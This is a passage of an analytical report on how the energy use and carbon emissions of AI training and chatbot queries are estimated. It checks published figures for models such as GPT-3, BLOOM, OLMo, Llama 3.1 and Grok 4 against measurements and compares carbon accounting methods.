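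Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested estimates of energy use alone. Fischer plugged a workstation with an Nvidia RTX 4090 into a household energy meter costing less than €10. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each experiment, and a short program read the digits. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, repeated everything three times, and varied the settings. CodeCarbon ran at the same time. For the fixed estimate, Fischer multiplied the running time by 300 watts, the calculator's value for the card.

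The fixed estimate was up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones, because the real power depended on the model. Magistral, a language model with 24 billion parameters, drew 534 watts at the wall. Part of the underestimate arose because the calculator's table lists the RTX 4090 below Nvidia's rating of 450 watts.

CodeCarbon tracked the differences between models much better, but its totals were consistently 20 to 30% too low. It did not measure the power used by cooling, lost in the power supply or drawn by the computer's other components. When Fischer ran the image classifiers on the processor alone, the errors of both methods were more than ten times larger in almost every case. Those errors are in watt-seconds for the same 1,000 images, which a processor takes much longer to classify, so the percentage errors may not have grown as much.

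All of these results come from one machine. On the H100 server, Kocher and colleagues found that CodeCarbon's estimate was only 10.3% too low, partly because it overestimated the power drawn by memory. The software adds 3 watts for every 8 gigabytes of memory, which came to 750 watts on this server, but the memory drew only 12 watts. The excess offset most of the power that the software could not measure.

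Fischer compared CodeCarbon's estimates with all the power the computer drew. Rodriguez and colleagues judged CodeCarbon more favourably because they excluded the power the computer used when idle. They trained four models on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug, subtracted the idle power, and found that CodeCarbon's estimates were close to the remainder. In the same tests, Green Algorithms' estimates were far too high with its default setting, which assumes every component runs at full load, but about as accurate as CodeCarbon's when it was given the real utilisation.

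Tracking software can also mislead when researchers use it to check another estimate. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, relied on EcoLogits, a calculator that works from a model's size and the length of its answers. In 31 test runs, the median ratio of CodeCarbon's estimate to EcoLogits' was 0.9, so EcoLogits looked about 11% too high. If CodeCarbon was 20 to 30% too low on those machines, as it was on Fischer's machines, EcoLogits was 11 to 22% too low.

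Some researchers accept the shortfall because they only want to compare models. *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document* (2026) cites Fischer's result and argues that a consistent error leaves its comparisons intact. That is probably true of the ranking. However, Enskat and Wiesner, like Kocher and colleagues, found that the missing part was closer to a fixed number of watts than a fixed percentage. Omitting the same number of watts from a light load and a heavy one makes the percentage difference between them look larger than it is.

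### A meter on the machine

A meter outside the computer measures the power drawn by everything inside it. Cheap meters are accurate enough for most purposes. The socket meter used in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) had a maximum error of 3.5%. The laboratory instrument on the H100 server was accurate to a fraction of a percent.

It is hard to decide how much of the total belongs to the job, because a server uses power even when idle. Subtracting the idle power gives the extra energy that the job caused, while leaving it in also counts the energy needed to keep the machine available. The amount of power that the sensors miss also changes with the load. On the H100 server, they missed 783 watts at idle, 811 during a moderate calculation and 941 in a stress test. Measuring whole racks in a data centre takes built-in equipment rather than a household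 plug meter, so figures of this kind for commercial services have to come from the operator, as with Google's later metering of its own chatbot.

### Two figures for the P100

The 2019 and 2021 figures for a P100 running the big Transformer, 189 and 296 watts, are both reasonable readings of different things.

Strubell and colleagues trained the model for up to a day on a single Nvidia Titan X rather than a P100. They sampled the GPU's power with nvidia-smi and read the power of the processor and memory from Intel's counter. They then multiplied the GPU's power by eight, to match the eight P100s in the original Transformer paper, and added the power of the processor and memory.

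Google's researchers measured P100s in a data centre and counted everything in the rack, including fans, power supplies and the network switch. They also pointed out that the two teams used different versions of the program and different processors, and suggested that nvidia-smi might have sampled too rarely.

Fischer's results suggest that the boundary could explain 44 to 76% of the gap. If the 2019 reading was 20 to 30% too low for the same reasons as CodeCarbon's, the full draw would have been 236 to 270 watts per GPU. The different card, program and processor could account for the rest of the gap.

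The 296-watt figure is the better input for the energy formula. PUE does not cover the fans and power supplies inside a server because they count as computing equipment, so multiplying 189 watts by a PUE of 1.58 still leaves out the power they use.

### How large a power error can be

Physical limits keep errors in power estimates small. A chip cannot run far above its rated power for long, and a working chip's power draw never falls close to zero, because staying switched on and moving data take a good deal of power.

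Enskat and Wiesner found that a GPU's power draw varies much less than its utilisation. They trained language models on six types of GPU, with batches of 1 to 128 pieces of text. On the A100, utilisation rose from 0.4% with the smallest batch to 28.1% with the largest, a factor of 70, while power rose only from 189 to 307 watts, a factor of 1.6. Across all six chips, utilisation changed by a factor of 36 to 72 and power by a factor of 1.1 to 2.0. Someone who assumed the wrong batch size could therefore misestimate the hours by a factor of dozens, but the power by a factor of two at most.

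In the tests above, the largest error for a big training run was a factor of 1.84, from using the rated power of a TPU v3. The largest underestimate was a factor of 0.56, for Magistral on the RTX 4090. Only the estimate for the lightly loaded H100 was off by more than a factor of two, and only for the chip without its server. When an estimate is ten or more times too high or too low, most of the error must come from something else, such as the amount of computation, the hours, the carbon intensity or the list of activities counted.

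## What is counted as training

The 2019 architecture search estimate was too high because it counted computation that Google never ran. Estimates of ordinary training runs are more often too low, because they leave out the power that servers draw while chips wait for data and the energy used to train many trial models before the released one. Even a correct estimate of the final run can cover only a fraction of the energy that went into the model.

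### GPT-3 at peak speed

One early estimate of GPT-3's training energy was about seven times too low, although it covered the same final run as the later figure. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, introduced a program that reads a computer's power sensors while a model trains and predicts the total for the whole run. In an appendix, they also estimated GPT-3's energy use from its published computation. They assumed that OpenAI used the fastest version of Nvidia's V100 chip, and that every chip ran at peak speed and drew its rated power of 250 watts. They used a PUE of 1.125, Microsoft's average for new data centres in 2015.

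1. 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ 130 trillion per second = 2.42 billion chip-seconds, or 671,000 accelerator-hours
2. 671,000 hours × 250 watts = 168 MWh
3. 168 MWh × 1.125 = 189 MWh

The later figure, which Patterson and colleagues calculated from OpenAI's own measurements of speed and power, was 1,287 MWh. The error ratio is 0.15, and nearly all of it comes from the speed:

| Input | 2020 estimate | 2021 figure | Effect on the estimate |
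|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 130 | 24.6 | 5.3 times too low |
| Power per chip | 250 W | 330 W | 1.3 times too low |
| PUE | 1.125 | 1.10 | 2% too high |
| Energy | 189 MWh | 1,287 MWh | 6.8 times too low |

The chips ran at about a fifth of their peak speed. If Anthony and colleagues had assumed 30% utilisation, they would have estimated 629 MWh, about half the later figure.

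The power figure is too low because 250 watts covers only the GPU, not its share of the server's power. Elsewhere in the same paper, Anthony and colleagues found that the GPU accounted for only 50 to 60% of the energy their program recorded on their own machine, and they warned against counting only the GPU. They also wrote that GPT-3's training "may emit up to" 85 tonnes, but their method gave something closer to a minimum, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. Patterson and colleagues put the emissions at 552 tonnes.

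### BLOOM, with and without the idle machines

BLOOM's developers published much more about its training than OpenAI did about GPT-3's. They trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, with 384 Nvidia A100 chips over 118 days, and logged 1,082,990 GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues multiplied those hours by the A100's rated power of 400 watts to get 433 MWh. They assumed the rated power because they could not record the actual draw for the whole run but had seen that the chips were busy nearly all the time. At 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the run emitted 24.7 tonnes.

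Luccioni and colleagues then measured how much power the rest of the system used. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching on the servers without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. The training program therefore accounted for 54.5% of the power. They multiplied the other 91 kilowatts by the length of the run, which added 257 MWh and 14.6 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

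"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" also counts 11.2 tonnes of emissions from manufacturing the equipment. Nvidia did not publish the emissions from making its GPUs, so the paper uses an outside estimate of 150 kilograms each, which is a lower bound. For the servers it uses 2,500 kilograms, the manufacturer's figure for a similar model. It spreads both over six years of use at 85% occupancy and assigns BLOOM its share. It leaves out the network switches and cooling equipment for lack of data. Manufacturing makes up 22% of the 50.5-tonne total, in large part because France's clean electricity kept the emissions from running the equipment low.

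The total seems to count some electricity twice. A chip's rated power already includes what it draws when idle, and the 64 kilowatts for idle servers include the idle GPUs again. At their rated power, 384 chips would draw 154 kilowatts, but training added only 109. If the whole system drew the measured 200 kilowatts throughout the run, it used about 564 MWh and emitted 32 tonnes. The 433 MWh then has an error ratio of 0.77, and adding the idle energy gives 690 MWh, a ratio of 1.22. The usual shortcut of multiplying the 433 MWh by the centre's PUE of 1.2 gives 520 MWh, which is closest to the 564 MWh, probably because the high power rating makes up for the server parts it leaves out.

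BLOOM's final run was also only part of the project. Members of BigScience used 3.46 million GPU-hours and 1,163 MWh in all. A model with 104 billion parameters took 267 MWh, a 1-billion-parameter model 159 and a 13-billion-parameter one 87. Testing the models took 43 MWh. Anyone who asks how much BLOOM emitted can find at least six answers:

| What the figure covers | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
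| Final run, GPUs at rated power | 24.7 |
| The same, multiplied by PUE | 30 |
| Final run, with idle equipment | 39.3 |
| Final run, with idle equipment and manufacture | 50.5 |
| Whole project, GPUs at rated power | 66.3 |
| Whole project, with idle equipment and manufacture | 124 |

The 123.8-tonne total is probably too low. Luccioni and colleagues calculated 73.3 tonnes for idle equipment and manufacturing across the whole project, but added this to the 50.5 tonnes from the final run alone. Adding it to the whole project's 66.3 tonnes gives about 140 tonnes.

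### Experiments before the final run

Experiments can use far more computation than the training run they prepare for. In their 2019 paper, Strubell and colleagues used logs from the development of LISA, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences and marks who did what to whom. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, mostly to search for good settings. The jobs took 239,942 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 60 GPUs running day and night throughout. Training the model once takes 120 GPU-hours, so the project used about 2,000 times as much computation as a single run.

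However, the model was small, and the whole project used about 82 MWh, less than a fifth of the energy used by BLOOM's final run. Researchers can run thousands of trials only when each one uses little compute. Applying the same multiple of 2,000 to GPT-3's 3.55 million accelerator-hours would give 7.1 billion hours, or 81 years on 10,000 chips.

Patterson and colleagues similarly argued that developers of models that take a month to train probably experiment on smaller tasks instead. One automated search they cite took about as much computation as the final training. Meta's researchers likewise estimated that the total footprint of OPT, a language model about as large as GPT-3, was roughly twice that of its final training run.

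The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models and how it built them, has made the most detailed measurements. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the institute's OLMo series. The researchers logged GPU power several times a second on one server during each run and scaled it up to all the servers. The 813 development runs used 459 MWh and the 13 full training runs used 913 MWh, so the total was 1.5 times the energy of the full training runs alone. Because the researchers measured only the GPUs, both figures are too low, but the ratio between them should be fairly reliable.

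The multiplier still depends on which runs count as final. Six of the 13 fully trained models were internal experiments that the institute never released. Counting their 84 MWh as development raises it to about 1.7.

Morrison and colleagues reported that development used about half as much energy as the final training, or about a third of the total. Later papers have misquoted this result. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites it for the statement that extra training runs can make up at least half of the total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives development's share in Morrison's own earlier paper as about 50%.

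That 2026 paper covers Olmo 3, a newer family from the same institute, and finds a much larger share for development. Final runs took 1.49 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, a multiplier of 5.6. The increase comes mostly from the stages that follow pretraining, the long first run on general text. After pretraining, developers now train the model on selected data, then to follow instructions, and often to reason through problems at length. Each of these stages needs its own trials but has a short final run. Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, but more than 91% in every stage that teaches the model to follow instructions or reason.

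The multiplier of 5.6 excludes 4.9 million GPU-hours that the institute used on a different supercomputer to generate artificial training text. With those included, the project used about 12,300 MWh, which is 6.3 times the 1,947 MWh used by the final runs.

Commercial developers seem to spend an even smaller share on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI, covers three companies. Denain and Wu had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the documents each company filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from each released model's FLOP, assuming a utilisation of 15 to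 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| Project | Final runs | Everything counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, 2018 | 120 GPU-hours | 239,942 GPU-hours | 2,000 |
| BLOOM, 2022 | 433 MWh | 1,163 MWh | 2.7 |
| OLMo series, 2025 | 913 MWh | 1,372 MWh | 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 1.49 million GPU-hours | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 5.6 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of spending | $5 billion | 10.4 |
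| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% of spending | $141 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | 12.3% of spending | $216 million | 8.1 |

Excluding LISA, the multipliers range from 1.5 to 10.4. Some of that spread reflects real differences in how the organisations work. OpenAI has to find out for itself which ideas work at a large scale, while a company that is further behind can copy the ones that succeeded. MiniMax's low multiplier fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

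The units also differ. BLOOM's multiplier is 2.7 in energy but 3.2 in GPU-hours, because the team did much of its early work on V100s, which have a lower power rating than the A100s in the final run. Spending is a less direct guide to energy, because a company pays for a rented chip even when it sits idle between experiments and draws much less power than in training. In the OLMo runs, a chip drew over 600 watts while training and just over 100 while the system saved its progress. The multipliers for the three companies would therefore probably be lower in energy than in dollars.

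The company figures are also uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final training cost, and Denain and Wu estimate that model's cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Z.ai's reported spending leaves out the machines it owns, so its true multiplier may be higher than 8.1.

Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research, including work on models it never released, whereas the Allen Institute counted only the work towards one family of models. So although their figures agree, they measure different things. Morrison and colleagues nonetheless see their 82% for Olmo 3's development as confirmation that the same pattern holds at small and large developers.

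Patterson and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers might develop a rule of thumb for estimating the whole footprint from the final run. The range above is too wide for a single multiplier to work, but every multiplier in it is well above 1, so the final run alone understates the total. Even an accurate estimate of the final run has an error ratio of about 0.67 against the total for OLMo and about 0.16 against the total for Olmo 3.

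### GPT-4 and Grok 4

For the largest commercial models, outsiders have to guess the amount of computation as well, and developers have published no measured figures to check the estimates against. Estimates of GPT-4's training emissions differ by a factor of about three. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index gave 5,184 tonnes, according to Outlook Business in *Training Latest AI Models Emits 250x More Carbon Than an Average American*. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* gives 15,000 tonnes, using the method that greatly overestimated BLOOM's emissions.

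The blog post *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* also gives the figure of 15,000 tonnes, which Masley describes as a high-end estimate, used partly to allow for failed training runs. The other paper leaves out failed runs. If 15,000 tonnes is right for the final run alone, it is too low once failed runs are added.

The AI Index's figure of 588 tonnes for GPT-3 is only 7% above that of Patterson and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the Index's GPT-4 figure is accurate, because OpenAI had disclosed GPT-3's computation, speed and power by the time the Index made its estimate.

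Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 310,000 MWh of electricity, about 240 times the electricity estimated for GPT-3. Epoch AI based its estimates on what it knew of the resources used for the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up the training.

Dividing the energy by the hours gives 1,260 watts per chip, including the server and the data centre. The Olmo 3 final runs come to about 1,310 watts on the same type of chip, based on measured GPU power and Epoch AI's own allowance for the rest of the server. The power assumption is therefore reasonable, and most of the uncertainty is in the number of hours.

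Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's computation, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, allows a rough check on the hours. To do that much in 246 million hours, each chip would have had to average 565 trillion FLOP per second. That is 57% of the H100's peak in the number format most developers use, and Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical. At 40%, the run would have needed about 350 million hours and 440,000 MWh. However, the chip's peak is about 1.5 times higher in a less precise format, and an outsider cannot tell which format xAI used. If it used the less precise one, utilisation would have been 37%, within the typical range, and the original hours could be right.

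The emissions estimates differ by more than the uncertainty about hours would suggest. Epoch AI gives about 150,000 tonnes, assuming electricity from gas. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives 72,816 tonnes. With Epoch AI's energy figure, the lower estimate would imply a carbon intensity of 0.23 kg per kWh, about half of what Epoch AI used. The two estimates must therefore be based on different amounts of electricity, different sources, or both.

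Everyday comparisons for training energy also depend on what they count. Epoch AI writes that training Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is 77,500 kWh per person, which must include fuel for cars, heating and industry as well as electricity. The same 310,000 MWh would supply electricity to about 29,500 average American homes for a year.

These Grok 4 figures cover only the final training, and xAI has not published how much computation its experiments took. If xAI's multiplier were in the range of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, including the experiments would raise the total by far more than the twofold difference between the two emissions estimates.

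In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Epoch can list only runs that have some public information, so a developer that disclosed nothing about its chips or training time could have done a larger one since.

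## From electricity to emissions

Multiplying electricity use by the grid's carbon intensity gives the emissions from that electricity. Carbon intensity can differ tenfold between grids, so two estimates based on the same electricity use can also differ tenfold. Companies may also subtract the clean energy they buy, and some totals include the emissions from making the machines.

Training GPT-3 used 3.0 times as much electricity as training BLOOM (1,287 MWh compared with 433 MWh) but produced 22 times the emissions (552 tonnes compared with 24.7 tonnes). The gap in emissions was larger because GPT-3's electricity had a carbon intensity of 429 grams per kWh, compared with 57 for BLOOM, which was trained on the mostly nuclear French grid.

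Unlike BLOOM's energy figure, GPT-3's includes cooling and the rest of the server. Multiplying BLOOM's figure by its PUE of 1.2 lowers the ratios of GPT-3 to BLOOM to 2.5 for energy and 19 for emissions. The carbon intensity used for GPT-3, an assumed US average, has a larger effect on the emissions ratio. Using the carbon intensities of Microsoft's US regions instead would put GPT-3's emissions between 13 times BLOOM's, for the cleanest region, and 38 times, for the dirtiest.

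A model that uses less electricity can emit more. In a comparison by Luccioni and colleagues, Meta's OPT used 324 MWh, a quarter less than BLOOM, but emitted 70 tonnes, nearly three times as much.

### Grids in a survey of 95 models

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, tested how much the grid affects training emissions. They sampled 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 on five tasks, including image classification and machine translation. They emailed each paper's first author to ask where the model had trained, on what hardware and for how long. About 15% replied, which gave them data on 95 models. To estimate emissions, they multiplied training hours by the chips' rated power and the location's yearly average carbon intensity.

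Coal, gas or oil was the main source of electricity for 73 of the 95 models, and hydroelectric or nuclear power for the other 22. Grids that ran mainly on coal emitted an average of 512 grams per kWh, and those that ran mainly on hydroelectric power emitted an average of 101. Some individual grids were far cleaner, so a few models emitted about a hundredth as much as others that used similar amounts of energy.

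Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia concluded that carbon intensity and training time explain most of the variation in emissions. The chips' power mattered much less, because it ranged only from 180 to 300 watts. They also found no clear link between higher emissions and better accuracy, apart from a weak one in image classification.

All 95 models together emitted about 253 tonnes, less than half the estimate for GPT-3 alone. The paper also gives average emissions per model of 487 tons for 2015–16 and 2,020 tons for 2020–22, which is impossible if the total is 253 tonnes. The averages are probably in kilograms, mislabelled as tons.

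These estimates do not use measured power or account for data center overhead (PUE). The authors who replied may also differ from the 85% who did not. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did not count carbon offsets or clean energy contracts, but they took some carbon intensities from company reports, which can include local renewable energy.

### Changes by hour and year

A grid's carbon intensity also changes as the wind rises or the sun sets. In 2020 Google began moving non-urgent computing to the hours with the most carbon-free power. The yearly average intensity is usually adequate for estimating emissions from a training run that lasts months, because the run continues day and night, but it is less reliable for a job that takes a few hours.

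An old average can be misleading too. Luccioni and colleagues used 57 grams per kWh for BLOOM, which trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) used 21.7 grams, the French figure for 2024, for a later model trained on the same supercomputer. At that intensity, BLOOM's emissions would be 9.4 tonnes instead of 24.7. The two intensities may differ partly because French electricity changed and partly because the figures come from different providers.

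### Subtracting purchased clean energy

Companies usually follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for emissions accounting that has two methods for purchased electricity. The location-based method uses the average mix of the local grid. The market-based method uses the electricity a company has contracted to buy, so clean energy purchases lower the total.

The purchases are certificates, each representing one MWh of renewable generation. A company can buy them together with the power, often through a long-term contract with a wind or solar farm. Patterson and colleagues explain that the rules tie a certificate only loosely to the electricity it covers. For example, a company that uses 1 MWh in Georgia in July can cancel the emissions with 1 MWh of clean energy generated in Montana in November.

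Google's researchers used a stricter rule, hourly matching. For each hour, they subtracted only the clean energy that Google had bought on the same local grid in that hour, so a surplus at night could not cancel a shortfall the next afternoon.

The architecture search from 2018 shows how much the rule matters. The search used 7.5 MWh in Georgia, where Google's purchases made no difference under hourly matching. Patterson and colleagues calculated that repeating it in Iowa, where Google buys a lot of wind power, would have cut the emissions from 3.2 to 0.6 tonnes:

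| The same 7.5 MWh | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, local grid | 431 | 3.2 t |
| Iowa, local grid | 478 | 3.6 t |
| Iowa, after hourly matching | 80 | 0.6 t |
| Either state, if yearly purchases cover all use | 0 | 0 t |

Without the wind purchases, moving the search to Iowa would have raised its emissions by 11%, because Iowa's grid was dirtier than Georgia's. The zero in the last row is based on Google's statement that since 2017 it has bought as much renewable energy each year as it uses.

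The apparent error of the 2019 estimate also depends on which row is used. The estimate of 284 tonnes is 88 times the Georgia figure but about 470 times the Iowa figure after matching, even though its error in electricity use is the same in both cases.

### Google's 0.03 grams per prompt

Google's emissions figure for its Gemini chatbot is market-based. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured energy use on the company's own machines and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent. They calculated emissions from electricity at 94 grams per kWh, Google's market-based average for 2024, which gives 0.023 grams per prompt. Other emissions, chiefly from making the hardware, add 0.010 grams.

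The paper also gives Google's location-based average for 2024, 345 grams per kWh. At that intensity, using 0.24 Wh emits 0.083 grams. Including hardware brings the total to 0.093 grams, about three times the published figure.

The accounting method also affects the reported improvement. Elsworth and colleagues found that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in a year, through a 33-fold cut in energy and a 1.4-fold cut in carbon intensity. Google's location-based carbon intensity fell only from 366 to 345 grams. By that method emissions fell about 35-fold, so most of the improvement remains under either method.

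### Disclosures by Meta and Mistral

According to Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a family of three language models from 2024, training took 39.3 million GPU-hours and emitted 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. The market-based total is zero because Meta matches 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy, according to the version of the card on NVIDIA's website.

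The market-based figure is zero for all three models, so it can't be used to compare their emissions. By the location-based method, the largest model emitted 8,930 tonnes and the smallest emitted 420.

Meta's location-based total is also an estimate, based on the chips' rated power of 700 watts each. At that power, the chips would have used 27,500 MWh before cooling and other overheads. Dividing the emissions by that energy gives 414 grams per kWh, almost the same as the US average of 385 grams that Meta used in *LLaMA* multiplied by a PUE of 1.08. Meta may therefore have used a national average again, rather than the carbon intensity of the grids that supplied its chips.

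The French developer Mistral AI chose the location-based method and included manufacturing. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle assessment of the language model Mistral Large 2. Such an assessment adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to use. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, the French environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

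The assessment puts the model's footprint at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral AI describes these figures both as the footprint of training and as the impact "after 18 months of usage", so they may include some inference. The announcement gives no electricity figure, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of energy use, the grid and manufacturing.

Mistral AI also reports 1.14 grams for a 400-token reply from its chatbot, 38 times Google's 0.03. Using location-based accounting for Google's figure reduces the ratio to about 12. The models and reply lengths differ, so neither ratio shows which company runs its service more efficiently.

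### Manufacturing emissions

The emissions from making a chip do not depend on the grid that later powers it. Their share of the total therefore grows as the electricity gets cleaner.

Léobet and colleagues calculated this share for Jean Zay's Nvidia H100 section, which trained the French open model Lucie 7B. In a year, electricity accounted for 223.5 tonnes of the section's emissions, and manufacturing and a few smaller sources accounted for 194.2 tonnes. Dividing the total by the GPU-hours delivered gave 36.7 grams per GPU-hour, or 21.1 tonnes for Lucie's 574,564 hours.

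Manufacturing was reported as 46% of the total, but that figure includes 18 tonnes a year from leaked refrigerant and backup diesel. Without those, the share is 42%. If the same machines had used the same amount of electricity at 429 grams per kWh, the US average used for GPT-3, manufacturing would have made up only about 4% of the total, and Lucie's footprint would have been about 230 tonnes instead of 21.

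The results also depend on the assumed lifetime of the equipment. Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making the chips and servers over ten years, while Luccioni and colleagues used six for BLOOM. Using six years would raise the H100 section's annual manufacturing emissions from 75 to 125 tonnes. The figure of 164 kilograms for each GPU comes from Nvidia and covers only part of the manufacturing chain. Mistral AI also had to approximate the emissions from making its GPUs.

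Hardware and other non-electricity sources account for about 30% of the emissions from Google's prompt by the market-based method and 11% by the location-based method, which uses the grid average. Elsworth and colleagues conclude from the market-based figures that most of the emissions come from electricity, and the location-based figures support that conclusion more strongly.

### Whether purchased clean energy should count

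Google argues that its purchases should count because they add clean power to the grid. Patterson and colleagues argue that long-term contracts guarantee a wind or solar farm's income for years, which makes the farm easier to finance. They write that Google's contracts had led to more than $7 billion of new investment by September 2019. Nobody can trace which electrons reach a data centre, but in their view the overall effect is the same as using the clean power directly.

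Reviewers of an early draft of that paper objected that running a job in a clean data centre merely pushes other work into a dirtier one. Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres have idle capacity and room to expand, and that more demand for renewable energy leads to more supply.

Critics doubt that supply responds so readily. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* argues that the accounting rules for "green" electricity do little to speed up decarbonisation, and that competition for low-carbon power is likely to grow. In *The environmental impact of ICT*, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) warn that large new users in northern Sweden, where plentiful energy attracts data centres, could worsen the energy shortage in the south. They also cite criticism that market-based reporting makes the emissions of large technology companies look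 much lower than they are.

The disagreement is about whether a purchase causes clean generation that would not otherwise exist, which accountants call additionality. A contract that finances a new wind farm has a good claim to additionality, but a certificate from an old dam that would have run anyway has almost none. Hourly matching ensures that the clean power is generated at the right place and time, but it does not show that the purchase caused the generation.

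Emissions estimates can also count the same clean power twice. This happens if Google subtracts the output of an Iowa wind farm while other users in Iowa apply a grid average that includes that farm.

The location-based figure is the right one for checking an outside estimate, because an outsider who multiplies energy use by a grid average is estimating location-based emissions. Even an exactly correct estimate would look too high beside Meta's market-based figure of zero.

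### Gas turbines on the site

A grid's average carbon intensity can be wrong for a data centre that generates its own electricity. Some developers now burn gas on site because they cannot get a large enough grid connection quickly. Grok 4's developer, xAI, has used gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, since 2024. Drawing on IEA projections, Rottenberg and colleagues expect gas and coal to supply about half of data centres' electricity worldwide in the near term.

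Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 assumed gas power and came to 150,000 tonnes for 310,000 MWh, or about 484 grams per kWh. Using the US average of 385 grams would give about 119,000 tonnes, an error ratio of 0.8. The error would be larger where the local grid is clean. In April 2020, the grid at Google's North Carolina data centre emitted 201 grams per kWh, and using that figure for a gas-powered site would give an error ratio of 0.42. Where the grid runs mostly on coal, using the grid average would overestimate emissions, because gas turbines can emit less.

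Renewable energy certificates cannot cancel the emissions from gas turbines that a company runs itself. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, certificates apply only to purchased electricity, and the turbines' emissions count as the company's direct emissions. Meta used certificates to report market-based emissions of zero for training Llama 3.1, but a developer that trained a model entirely on its own gas turbines could not do the same.

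## Energy per chatbot query, calculated from specifications

The best-known estimate of chatbot energy use is that a question to OpenAI's ChatGPT takes about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a web search. Ten such questions would use 30 Wh, about a thousandth of an average American household's daily electricity.

The estimate comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a short commentary in the journal *Joule*. Alex de Vries, a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, used other people's published figures. He divided the electricity used by ChatGPT's servers by the number of requests, and separately multiplied an old figure for a web search's energy use by ten.

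### ChatGPT's servers in early 2023

The server count came from Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an article for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. To estimate what ChatGPT cost to run, they assumed that 13 million people a day each received 15 responses, for a total of 195 million responses a day, averaging 2,000 tokens each. They also assumed a model the size of GPT-3 and hardware that stood idle half the time. On those assumptions, OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips.

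De Vries turned this into electricity using the server's rated power of 6.5 kilowatts:

1. 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day
2. 564 MWh ÷ 195 million responses = 2.9 Wh

De Vries wrote that a request took "at most" 2.9 Wh, and most people who repeated the figure dropped those two words. The figure is a maximum only for the servers' power use, because the calculation assumes they draw full power even during the half of the day when they are idle. It leaves out cooling, which would add perhaps a tenth. Patel and Ahmad's estimate of the number of servers could be too high or too low, and they asked readers to challenge their assumptions.

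Four days after the first article, Patel and Ahmad reported in *Peeling The Onion's Layers* (2023) that 84 real answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot averaged about 350 tokens, including text that users never see. Their earlier figure of 2,000 tokens was a guess, though ChatGPT's answers may be longer than a search engine's. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the answer, 350 tokens would reduce the estimate from 2.9 Wh to 0.5 Wh. De Vries's commentary appeared eight months later and used the server count from the first article.

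The commentary also gives 6.9 to 8.9 Wh for a Google search answered by a language model. For the upper figure, de Vries took Patel and Ahmad's estimate that Google would need 512,821 servers and divided the servers' daily energy use by 9 billion searches. But Patel and Ahmad had assumed 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Dividing by their number gives 2.9 Wh again, because they had scaled up their ChatGPT model. The 8.9 Wh figure is higher only because it uses a smaller number of searches than the server estimate assumed.

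De Vries found further support in BLOOM, which used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. BLOOM's team had measured a research service with few users and no batching, which means processing many users' requests together on one chip, as services usually do. The calculated estimate was high for a different reason, its assumed 2,000-token answer, so the two figures agree mostly by luck.

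### Ten times a web search

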